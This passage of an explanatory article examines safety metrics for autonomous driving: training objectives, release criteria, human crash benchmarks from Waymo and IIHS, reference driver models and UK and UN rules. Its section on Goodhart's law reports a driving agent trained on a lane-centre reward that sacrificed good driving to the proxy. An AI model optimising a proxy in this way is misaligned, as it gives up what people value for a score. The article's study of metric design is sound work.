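# Choosing Safety Metrics for Training and Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems

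## What does a safety metric do in an autonomous driving system?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, within set conditions, while it is switched on. Some of these systems need a human ready to take over when prompted, but robotaxis, the most familiar use, do not. Waymo, Alphabet's ride-hailing company, reports 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles driven with no human in the driving role, through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

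A safety metric is a number for judging how safely an autonomous driving system drives. Developers train the software to improve some of these metrics and use others to decide whether a new version can go on the road. The public mostly hears about another metric, how the cars' crash rate compares with that of human drivers.

The set conditions in the definition are the places, roads, speeds and weather in which an ADS's makers designed it to drive. Engineers call them the operational design domain. When Waymo began driverless trips in San Francisco and Phoenix, its conditions excluded freeways and parking lots in dense urban areas, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Companies widen the conditions as they gain confidence, for instance by adding freeways or denser fog.

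A safety metric can also change with operating conditions, even if nobody drives differently. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet of average human drivers would therefore cut its injury-crash rate by about 70 percent by moving from San Francisco to Phoenix.

### How a driving model gets onto the road

The fullest published description of the process is Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), though it is a company's account of its own work. It describes a Driver, which plans the car's path, a Simulator, which generates traffic for it to drive in, and a Critic, which grades the driving. The Driver practises in simulation through reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The Critic searches the records of real trips for poor driving.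 Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains the Driver on them, and tests the result in the Simulator. The new version goes out to the fleet only if the company's safety review finds no unreasonable risk. On the road, separate software checks each path the Driver proposes and can block it.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the system needs a good Critic because the Driver otherwise risks "grading its own homework". But according to the 2025 post, the Driver, Simulator and Critic all come from one underlying model. If that model misreads a situation, the same mistake could plausibly affect training, testing and evaluation. Neither post gives figures on how often this happens.

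Autonomous cars do not learn as they drive. GlobalAutoRegs explains that in regulated vehicles, retraining produces a new version of the software, which the maker must validate again before releasing it as a controlled update. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the United Nations' new rules for automated driving by the law firm Bennett Jones, notes that a system cannot rely on modifying itself in real time. A crash therefore does not change the software unless people decide to change it.

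### Three places where a metric acts

A safety metric can be used as a training objective, a release criterion or an outcome measure. People who argue about safety metrics often have different uses in mind.

A training objective is the quantity that a learning algorithm raises or lowers when it adjusts a driving model. It might combine points for progress towards the destination with a penalty for each simulated collision. The algorithm uses the objective for every adjustment without a human reviewing each one, so any flaw in the objective directly affects how the model drives.

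A release criterion is a test used to help decide whether a software version may drive on public roads. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes the twelve that Waymo uses. Several concern driving, such as predicted collision rates, obedience to traffic law, and how often the car stops where it should not. Others concern process, such as whether engineers have dealt with every known bug in scope. A safety board weighs all twelve together and can approve a version with conditions, such as capped mileage, a phased rollout or a ban on driving in certain weather. The paper omits the numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests are.

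An outcome measure counts real harm after deployment. The best-known example is on Waymo's public safety page, which gives 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million rider-only miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. Waymo calls this "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness by its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that before release the company predicts how the system will perform, and afterwards it checks the prediction against crash data.

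### Why the human crash rate is rarely a training objective

The 3.77 figure is a human crash benchmark, the rate at which human-driven vehicles crash on comparable roads. Such benchmarks serve mostly as part of an outcome measure, mainly because real crashes are too rare to train on. Waymo's published percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury in all 271.3 million miles.

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) analyzes how the rarity of dangerous situations affects learning. A neural network learns by estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters, from a batch of sample situations. Suppose that only dangerous situations hold useful information and that ordinary driving adds noise that averages out to zero. Let *p* be the share of samples that are dangerous, and define the rarity as *r* = −log₁₀ *p*. Under the further simplifying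 assumption that dangerous samples are as noisy as the rest, the variance of the ordinary gradient estimate is at least 10^*r* times that of an estimate that uses only the dangerous samples. If one sample in a million is dangerous, *r* is 6 and the variance is at least a million times as large. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, the ordinary method would need at least a million times as much data to reach the same precision.

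Liu and Feng acknowledge that their assumptions are simpler than real training conditions, but whatever the exact factor, a system that drives better meets fewer dangerous events and so can learn less from its own driving record.

Developers get around this by simulating collisions as often as they like, so a training objective may well contain a collision penalty. Including the human crash rate in such an objective, by subtracting it from the system's rate or dividing by it, would not change what the system learns, because the human rate is a fixed number. If *c* is the system's crash rate and *h* is the human one, the driving that minimizes *c* also minimizes *c* − *h* and *c*/*h*.

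The benchmark begins to matter when somebody uses it as a stopping point: good enough, ship it. That somebody is a manager, an investor or a regulator. "Optimised against a human benchmark" is therefore usually a description of a company's incentives, and seldom of the loss function, the formula that training minimises. (Human driving can enter training by another route, when developers have a model copy recorded human drivers, but copying how people drive is different from aiming at how often they crash.)

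The benchmark also applies at release. One of the twelve criteria that Favarò and colleagues list compares the system's predicted collision rates, broken down by severity, with an adjusted human benchmark. The prediction draws on collisions and near-collisions from testing and earlier operations, including simulations of how those events might have gone. Regulators are also moving toward a human benchmark. Rules that a UN vehicle-standards forum approved in June 2026 require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Their legal force is still partly pending. Under a United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July, the draft regulation will be considered adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

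### A metric as a ranking

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives a definition that covers all three uses. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action a car could take in each situation. A performance metric *J* gives each policy π a number, *J*(π), and ranks policy A above policy B if *J*(π_A) > *J*(π_B). *J*(π) is usually an average over the trips that the policy would produce. Choosing a metric therefore means choosing a ranking of every possible way of driving, including ways that nobody has thought of yet.

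Two sensible metrics can rank the same driving policies in opposite orders. For example, two hypothetical policies, "Early" and "Late", might each drive 100 million miles on the same streets. Early brakes even when a hazard is very unlikely, so other cars often rear-end it at low speed. Late brakes only when a hazard is fairly certain. It crashes less often, but when it misses a hazard, it crashes at high speed.

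| Invented policy | All injury crashes | Of these, serious | Injury crashes per million miles | Serious crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Late | 60 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.10 |

Late is safer than Early by the rate of all injury crashes, but five times as dangerous by the rate of serious ones. Combining the columns into one score still requires someone to decide how many lesser crashes a serious one is worth. If that number is *w*, Late scores 50 + 10*w* and Early scores 98 + 2*w*, and the two tie at *w* = 6. Early is therefore the safer driver for anyone who thinks a serious crash is more than six times as bad as a lesser one. More data would make the counts more precise, but it would not determine *w*.

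California requires companies to report how far their test cars travel per disengagement, which occurs when the automated mode switches off or the human safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues note that these takeovers often prevent collisions. A nervous safety driver can therefore lower the miles per disengagement and raise the miles per collision without any change to the software.

A metric can also give the same score to two policies that any passenger would tell apart. Knox and colleagues consider scoring a trip by the proportion of the route completed. A policy that always stops halfway and a policy that finishes half of its trips but never starts the rest both average 50 percent, though most people would rather have a ride cancelled than be left at the roadside. "Miles per bad event" metrics have a related weakness, since they cover only distance and a count of one type of event.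 Knox and colleagues list six other things that a full measure of driving should include, among them obeying the law and the passenger's experience.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of one they care about but that is harder to measure. Disengagements are not a very good proxy for danger. Ben Simpson, a safety researcher at the transport research company TRL, observes that the same system may disengage more often in a dense city than on a quiet motorway, so the raw count is of little use for judging which system is safer.

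According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. For example, lane position is a reasonable proxy for good driving among ordinary drivers, because those who keep to the centre of the lane are probably paying more attention than those who wander. But if a car is trained with a reward for every moment it spends near the centre, it loses points when it moves over to give a cyclist room. Stronger training will make it stay near the centre more reliably, even when it should move over.

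A mild version occurred in a 2018 project, cited by Knox and colleagues, that trained cars in a racing game with a reward for staying near the middle of the track. The project's researchers reported that the cars missed the best racing line, partly because they always tried to return to the middle. Of the 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 also rewarded a driving habit like this in place of a result.

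Goodhart's law applies when a system gives up something people value for something that merely used to correlate with it. Trading one valued thing for another is not by itself a sign of Goodhart's law. For example, if fuel cost and collisions are weighted correctly, a system that burns extra fuel to avoid a crash has made the right trade.

Goodhart's law can apply even when no algorithm optimises for the metric. Waymo's engineers keep what Favarò and colleagues call a "hillclimbing report", a set of frequently measured indicators that show whether a software change has improved performance. Favarò and colleagues note that these indicators are not the cost function of a formal optimisation. But engineers who keep the changes that raise a number and drop those that lower it are still selecting software by that number, only more slowly and with more chances to notice problems. A human crash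 benchmark can influence a system in the same way without appearing in its training code.

### The claim to test

Waymo reports an injury-crash rate 82 percent below its human benchmark. If the comparison is fair and the benchmark describes the right drivers, this looks like a direct counterexample to the claim that judging automated driving by human crash rates brings systems only to about human level. That claim is based on incentives. Once a company can show that its cars crash no more often than people do, further safety costs money and wins little extra approval, so progress should stall near the benchmark. The points above make this claim sound plausible, along with a second one, that judging systems by human crash rates leaves them open to unexpected failures. The second claim could be true even if the first is false.

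The point about unexpected failures would hold even if Waymo's figure were exactly right, because a crash rate is an average over the miles a fleet has already driven, in the conditions it encountered. Two systems with identical rates could behave completely differently in new situations.

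## How is a human crash benchmark calculated?

Waymo's figure of 82 percent fewer injury crashes compares its cars' rate of injury crashes per mile with that of human drivers. Waymo can calculate its own rate fairly directly, because it knows how far its cars have driven and must report their crashes to the federal government. Nobody keeps such a complete record of human driving, so researchers estimate the human rate from police reports and official mileage figures, and their choices can change the result severalfold.

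Estimates for San Francisco show how much these choices matter. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's driverless cars there had 35 percent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes for the same city. Both figures use the same federal crash reports.

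### From police reports to a rate

The first step is to choose an outcome. Waymo publishes comparisons for crashes with any reported injury, crashes with an airbag deployment, and crashes with a serious injury or death. It counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Severe outcomes are easier to match between humans and machines, since an airbag either deploys or does not, but they are rarer.

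The next step is to divide the number of crashed vehicles by miles driven, which gives the crashed-vehicle rate. It is easy to count crashes instead by mistake. In Waymo's example, two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but two vehicles crashed, so the crashed-vehicle rate is 1 per 100 miles. If a robotaxi travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, its operator records one crash in 100 miles, because the other car's miles are not in the fleet's total. The robotaxi has done as well as each human driver, but it looks twice as bad if its rate is compared with the human rate of 0.5 crashes per 100 miles.

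*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) identifies five earlier publications that mistakenly counted crashes instead of crashed vehicles when calculating the human crash rate. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, so this mistake makes the human rate about 44 percent too low.

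Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, also show what happens to the rate as they narrow the data to driving like Waymo's. These are their figures for San Francisco County in 2022:

| Data included | Crashed vehicles | Miles (millions) | Crashed vehicles per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reported crashes | 9,482 | 2,239 | 4.24 |
| Passenger vehicles only | 8,492 | 1,932 | 4.39 |
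| Passenger vehicles on surface streets | 5,049 | 862 | 5.86 |
| Of these, crashes with a reported injury | 3,426 | 862 | 3.98 |
| The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 5,015 | 862 | 5.82 |

Surface streets are all roads except freeways. Leaving out freeways raises the crash rate by a third, because freeways have no junctions and few pedestrians. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry et al., 2025) estimates that the injury-crash rate on surface streets is 1.7 to 2.8 times the freeway rate, depending on the city. A benchmark for all roads would therefore be too easy to beat for a fleet that drives only on freeways and too hard for one that never uses them.

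### Crashes that nobody reported

Police records miss many crashes because many drivers exchange details and never call the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, estimates that police never learn of about 32 percent of injury crashes and 60 percent of crashes that only damage property. Dividing the number of recorded injury crashes by 0.68, the share that police know about, gives an estimate of the total and raises the human injury crash rate by about 47 percent.

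This adjustment accounts for only part of Waymo's lead over human drivers. Without it, the overall human benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82 percent to about 74 percent.

The 32 percent is a national estimate that NHTSA derived from police and insurance data and a telephone survey. Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit every city. San Francisco's public health department compared hospital records with police reports and found no police report for 39 percent of severely injured vehicle occupants, 28 percent of severely injured pedestrians and 33 percent of severely injured cyclists. Police should be least likely to miss severe injuries, so the true share of unreported injury crashes in the city could well be above 32 percent. Scanlon and colleagues (2023) suggest comparing a fleet with both the corrected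 and the uncorrected injury rate, to give a range.

The uncertainty is much greater for crashes that cause only minor damage. Two published corrections assume that 60 percent and 84 percent of damage-only crashes go unreported. In San Francisco, they give human rates of 10.5 and 17.6 crashed vehicles per million miles, respectively, for crashes of any severity. A fleet with a rate of 14 could therefore be rated better or worse than human drivers, depending on the correction used. For this reason, Waymo's researchers recommend judging systems mainly by more severe crashes. Waymo does not correct its airbag and serious-injury benchmarks for underreporting, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons.

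### Weighting by where the fleet drives

Crash rates also vary within a city, and a robotaxi fleet does not spread its miles the way other drivers do. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, developed the method Waymo uses to adjust for this difference. It divides the map into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of the fleet's miles driven there. The benchmark is the sum of *sᵢhᵢ* over all cells, where *sᵢ* is the fleet's mileage share in cell *i* and *hᵢ* is the human crash rate.

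For example, suppose human drivers in a city have 8 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the outskirts, and drive equally far in each. Their average is 5. A robotaxi fleet that does 80 percent of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 crashes per million miles. Without this adjustment, the fleet would look 36 percent worse than human drivers even if it matched them on every street.

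The benchmark therefore depends partly on where the fleet drives, and would fall if Waymo expanded into quiet suburbs. Waymo's San Francisco benchmark of 6.71 is higher than the 5.82 in the table above. Some of the difference presumably comes from this weighting, though the two figures may also cover different years and boundaries.

### Which of the fleet's crashes count

Evaluators also need rules for which of the fleet's own crashes to count. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. At first this included any physical contact that caused damage, however slight. Waymo estimates that 41 percent of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

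An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set reporting thresholds closer to those for police reports, according to Teoh and colleagues. A drop in the number of reports after that date could therefore result from the new rule rather than safer driving. The change should affect counts of injury and airbag crashes much less, since Waymo says operators must report all of these.

Waymo leaves out reports in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked while waiting for customers. Police databases do not list untouched vehicles as part of a crash, and they treat parked cars as fixed objects. Counting these cases for Waymo alone would make its crash rate look too high.

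These exclusions are fair to both sides, but they leave out one kind of harm. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and the driver behind swerves into a cyclist, the cyclist's injury would not appear in Waymo's rate, because nothing hit the robotaxi. Human drivers who cause crashes this way are not counted either, so the comparison would not show whether robotaxis cause them more often than people do.

### How IIHS judged 736 crash narratives

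Waymo's method adds unreported crashes to the human total. Teoh and colleagues instead adjusted the automated total by removing crashes that people would not have reported.

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several reports on one incident, so the researchers removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They then discarded about a quarter because the incident happened off the public road, was not really a crash, or occurred while a human was driving, and two more because they had no usable description. That left 736 crashes across several companies.

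The three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name. They always answered yes if an airbag had deployed, and generally answered no if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. They accepted any judgment that two of the three shared and discussed the remaining cases.

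Teoh and colleagues judged 80 crashes to be reportable and another 79 to be possibly reportable. They counted both groups as reportable to avoid making the automated cars look safer than they were, which gave 159 crashes, or 22 percent of the total. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driving with no human at the wheel. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage data.

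The method relies on the researchers' judgment rather than a national estimate of unreported crashes, and companies had redacted parts of nearly all the crash descriptions. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at how often the federal data showed police involvement, and found it for 68 percent of the crashes they had marked yes, 42 percent of the maybes and 16 percent of the noes. The rates fall in the expected order, which is reassuring, but the researchers also take them as a sign that they had, if anything, counted too many crashes as reportable.

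That second inference is weaker. The "no" group is so large that 16 percent of it is about 92 crashes. Across all three groups, the police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. Police may take more interest in a minor crash when it involves a robotaxi, and their involvement does not always produce a crash report. But the check does not establish whether the count is too high or too low.

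### Why San Francisco has two answers

The 35 percent figure comes from 25 Waymo crashes in 16 million miles. That is 1.56 per million miles, against 2.40 for human drivers.

Waymo's crash rate was 10 percent below the human rate in 2023 and 31 percent below it in 2024, but the combined figure is 35 percent because of how Teoh and colleagues pooled the three years. Waymo drove 84 percent of its miles in 2024, when the human rate was lowest, while human drivers' miles were spread much more evenly across the years. Weighting each year's human rate by Waymo's mileage reduces the 35 percent to about 27 percent. Even the corrected figure is uncertain, because the official mileage for the area rose by more than a quarter in 2024, and Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in reporting.

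The choices of which crashes to count and which area to compare matter far more. The table below compares the IIHS crash counts for Waymo with two human benchmarks. One is the IIHS benchmark for the whole San Francisco urban area. The other is the 2022 benchmark for San Francisco County by Scanlon and colleagues, with no correction for unreported crashes.

| Outcome | Waymo's rate, from IIHS | Compared with the urban area | Compared with the county |
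|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes | 1.56 | 35% lower (human rate 2.40) | 73% lower (human rate 5.86) |
| Injury crashes | 0.31 | 76% lower (human rate 1.28) | 92% lower (human rate 3.98) |

In the same study, over the same years and area, the reduction is 35 percent for all police-reportable crashes but 76 percent for injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a similar difference in Waymo's earlier study of 7.1 million miles, which found a 55 percent reduction in police-reported crashes and an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes.

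One reason may be that automated cars avoid serious crashes better than minor ones. In California, though, incomplete records could produce the same pattern. Police there must report injury crashes to the state database, but not crashes that only damage property. Missing records would make the human rate for all crashes too low without affecting the rate for injury crashes.

The IIHS data are consistent with this. Injury crashes make up 53 percent of the human crash total in the San Francisco area, compared with 41 percent in Austin and 29 percent in Phoenix. If San Francisco had Austin's mix, its human rate would be about 3.1 and Waymo's reduction about 50 percent. With Phoenix's mix, the reduction would be about 64 percent. These figures are rough illustrations, since cities differ and Arizona requires reports of less costly damage. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues advise against using police-reported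 crashes to judge automated cars, partly because California's records are incomplete.

The choice of area matters about as much. The urban area in the IIHS benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco County during the study. In 2022 the county had about a tenth of the area's surface-street miles but nearly a third of the vehicles in injury crashes. Comparing Waymo with the county alone raises the reduction from 35 percent to 73 percent. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but consider the wider area a reasonable comparison. It is also easier to define consistently across the country. The county seems the better match for a fleet concentrated in the city.

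The two effects overlap, so they cannot be added. The county figures cover only 2022, while nearly all of Waymo's miles in the study came later. Still, comparing the IIHS crash count with a local injury benchmark gives almost the same result as Waymo's own 90 percent. This comparison does not correct for unreported crashes or weight by where the fleet drives.

The close agreement is partly luck. Waymo had only five injury crashes in the IIHS data for San Francisco. With so few crashes, the 76 percent reduction has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 43 to 92 percent, assuming crashes occur independently at a steady rate.

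Waymo's rate for its own cars is also 0.67, about twice the IIHS figure of 0.31. Waymo counts every crash in which someone alleges an injury, whereas Teoh and colleagues dropped those they thought nobody would have reported. Waymo's figures also cover a different period, running to June 2026, and include about five times as many miles in the area. Because Waymo's page combines all the years, it does not show how much of the difference comes from changes in the cars' driving.

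The 90 percent figure is the better estimate of Waymo's advantage in how often people get hurt on the streets where it drives. The 35 percent figure covers all reportable crashes, and it probably understates Waymo's advantage there too.

### The RAVE checklist and what remains uncorrected

The researchers who produced these two figures have agreed on how to make such comparisons. Teoh and Kidd of IIHS and several Waymo researchers helped write the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. It grew out of a two-day meeting in January 2024, according to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024). Other contributors to *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) included academics, an insurer and Cruise, a robotaxi company at the time.

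Under the checklist, researchers should use the same units for both groups of drivers and not compare crashes with crashed vehicles. They should also match crash severity and deal with differences in reporting. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that they should account for geography, road type and operating conditions. Studies should also be reproducible. Waymo publishes its crash list and its mileage by map cell, so outsiders can recalculate its results.

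The checklist also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a human benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both systems go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than humans, but the first system's crash rate is 25 percent below its benchmark and the second's is 50 percent below.

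Researchers who follow the checklist can still get different benchmarks, because they can only match conditions that somebody has measured. Neither Waymo nor IIHS adjusts for time of day, for instance. Chen and colleagues found that crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the mileage data behind Waymo's benchmark are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. If that is because Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night than humans do, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage. But the same percentages could arise if Waymo's cars compared less well with human drivers in the dark than in daylight, and researchers can't tell which explanation is right without mileage by hour.

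Differences in the mix of surface streets also complicate the comparison. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. IIHS could not adjust for this because it had no mileage data by speed limit. Waymo's weighting by location should account for some of the difference, but a single map cell can contain both a fast main road and a quiet side street.

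Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable, 31 involved an empty car. Property damage was the only harm in 81 percent of these, compared with 55 percent of the crashes with someone aboard the Waymo. Empty cars therefore lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving. This benefits the public, as long as empty cars do not add too much traffic, but it is little evidence of how well the car avoids collisions. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reductions in airbag crashes and injury crashes are both 82 percent. Empty cars therefore probably explain only a small part of its lead.

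## Which human driver should the system be compared with?

The human benchmarks that Waymo and IIHS use cover everyone who drives on the relevant streets, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A robotaxi that beats these benchmarks may still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 10 percent of a city's miles and crash five times as often per mile as everyone else. If everyone else has *r* crashes per million miles, the city's average is 0.9*r* + 0.1 × 5*r* = 1.4*r*. A fleet that matched the average would crash 40 percent more often per mile than the city's sober, attentive drivers.

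Waymo would probably still come out ahead if compared with careful drivers instead of average ones. It has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for average drivers, so careful drivers would do better than Waymo only if they crashed less than 18 percent as often as the average. That seems unlikely, partly because careful drivers still get hit by careless ones. Crash records can't confirm this, because nobody logs how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. So researchers either find a group of better drivers whose miles they can count, or build a model of a good driver and test it in simulation.

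### Drivers of the newest cars

Insurers know which cars they cover, so they can identify the drivers of new cars. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a comparison covering 25.3 million miles of automated driving. The comparison counted liability claims, which are demands for payment for injury or property damage. These claims reflect blame more closely than crash counts do, because a driver who is rear-ended at a red light seldom has to pay.

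Waymo's cars had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims. Human drivers would be expected to have about 78 and 26 over the same distance, based on Swiss Re's records of more than 200 billion miles of driving. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites these reductions of 88 percent and 92 percent, and notes that Waymo supplied the data on its own cars. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which often have automatic emergency braking and similar aids, the reductions were 86 percent and 90 percent.

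The newer cars therefore made a fairly small difference. The rounded percentages imply that their drivers had about 14 percent fewer property-damage claims per mile than the whole population, and about 20 percent fewer injury claims. The injury result is imprecise because it rests on only two claims. If claims arise independently, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 92 percent reduction runs from roughly 72 to 99 percent.

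People who own new cars differ from people who own old ones, so this benchmark changes the drivers as well as the equipment. It still includes drunk drivers.

### How a reference driver works

A reference driver is a model of how a specified kind of driver, such as a sober and attentive one, would respond in a given situation. Waymo's is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", a standard that no real person meets all the time.

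To use such a model, engineers take a dangerous situation, invented or reconstructed from a real crash, and decide when a driver could first have noticed the danger. The simulated driver brakes or steers once the model's response time has passed. The simulation calculates whether the vehicles still collide, at what speed, and how likely someone is to be hurt. The engineers then run the automated system through the same situation and compare the results.

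The response time matters most. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Waymo's researchers estimated it from real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict arose. They found that it depends on ramp-up time, roughly how long the evidence of danger takes to build up. People react faster to a car that swerves across the line than to one that drifts over slowly, because they are unsure for less time. NIEON's response time is a linear function of ramp-up time, and engineers can make the test stricter by lowering its intercept, which is much like choosing a quicker percentile of human drivers.

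In 2022, Waymo's researchers simulated real fatal crashes from the Phoenix area, with either NIEON or the company's own system as the driver responding to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5 percent of the crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 84 percent. Waymo's system avoided 75 percent and cut the risk by 93 percent.

These results are old and come from a company simulating its own product, but they show how much the comparison depends on which human driver is used. Waymo's system avoided three-quarters of the collisions that the real drivers had. Most of that benefit came from being sober and watching the road, since NIEON, which models such a driver, crashed in 37.5 percent of the cases. Waymo's system had only a third fewer collisions than NIEON.

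Waymo also uses this comparison as a release test, scoring both collisions and collisions that cause injury. The test covers only the responder's role, so it starts when a conflict appears and gives no credit for slowing down beforehand because a conflict seemed likely.

### The careful and competent driver of law

Laws usually describe a good driver in words rather than numbers. In Britain, careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* extends this benchmark to automated vehicles by requiring the government to write safety principles aimed at making them at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without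 these vehicles.

The official legislation site lists section 2 as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The Department for Transport published draft principles in June 2026, and its consultation closed on 9 September, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* by the law firm CMS. The principles will take effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve them.

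The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level that the Act permits. The Department for Transport argues that this standard is already higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or skilled but careless. It adds that nobody has defined a measurable standard above careful and competent, and that adding one would delay the benefits of automated cars. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence found the standard unambitious, given what the technology can do.

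The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. For some time, British fleets will be too small to give statistically meaningful results, and collisions can be counted only after a vehicle is in use, which is too late to help decide whether it should be allowed on the road. So the draft lists behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. If a developer compares its system with human drivers, they should be representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

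A system's behaviour is easier to judge before release than its effect on casualties, but the department's view that careful driving will reduce casualties is still an expectation. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that simulated tests focus on avoiding collisions and neglect the other behaviours that make up good driving.

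*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), governs systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a driver who can take over. An active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For situations without a specific test, the original 2021 text, as the legal database Lexploria reproduces it, requires performance at "the level at which a competent and careful human driver could minimize the risks". The amended version, in effect since January 2023, also requires the system to act in anticipation when a critical situation could become imminent.

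The broader UN rules for automated driving would require safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Bennett Jones identifies them as UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, No. 26. The rules are still in their objection period, and the Department for Transport expects the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries accept it.

But the new rules do not specify one mathematical model of the competent and careful driver. A proposed clarification to the UN's guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs lists under *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes this driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no approach would count as better than another. That leaves room for national differences and new methods, but two companies could both claim to match the careful driver while using models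 that behave quite differently.

### Do the UN's reference drivers drive like attentive people?

Regulation 157 includes detailed models of human drivers, but some of its tests imply a level of skill without mentioning a human. For example, a system must avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in if, shortly after that car crosses the lane marking, the time to collision is greater than *v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds. Time to collision is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course, and *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term is the shortest time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² could prevent a crash, and the 0.35 seconds allows for delay. At a closing speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the system must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision is more than about 1.2 seconds.

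The regulation offers two reference drivers as guidance for deciding more generally which crashes a person could have prevented. The "competent and careful" driver model begins to perceive a cut-in when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds, building up to a hard 7.6 m/s². The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars are heading and brakes gently or firmly depending on the threat.

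Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models against real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from an American study that had fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and radar. In each, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked in time. They reconstructed each event without the volunteer's braking, kept the car at a constant speed and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

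| Result | "Competent and careful" model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
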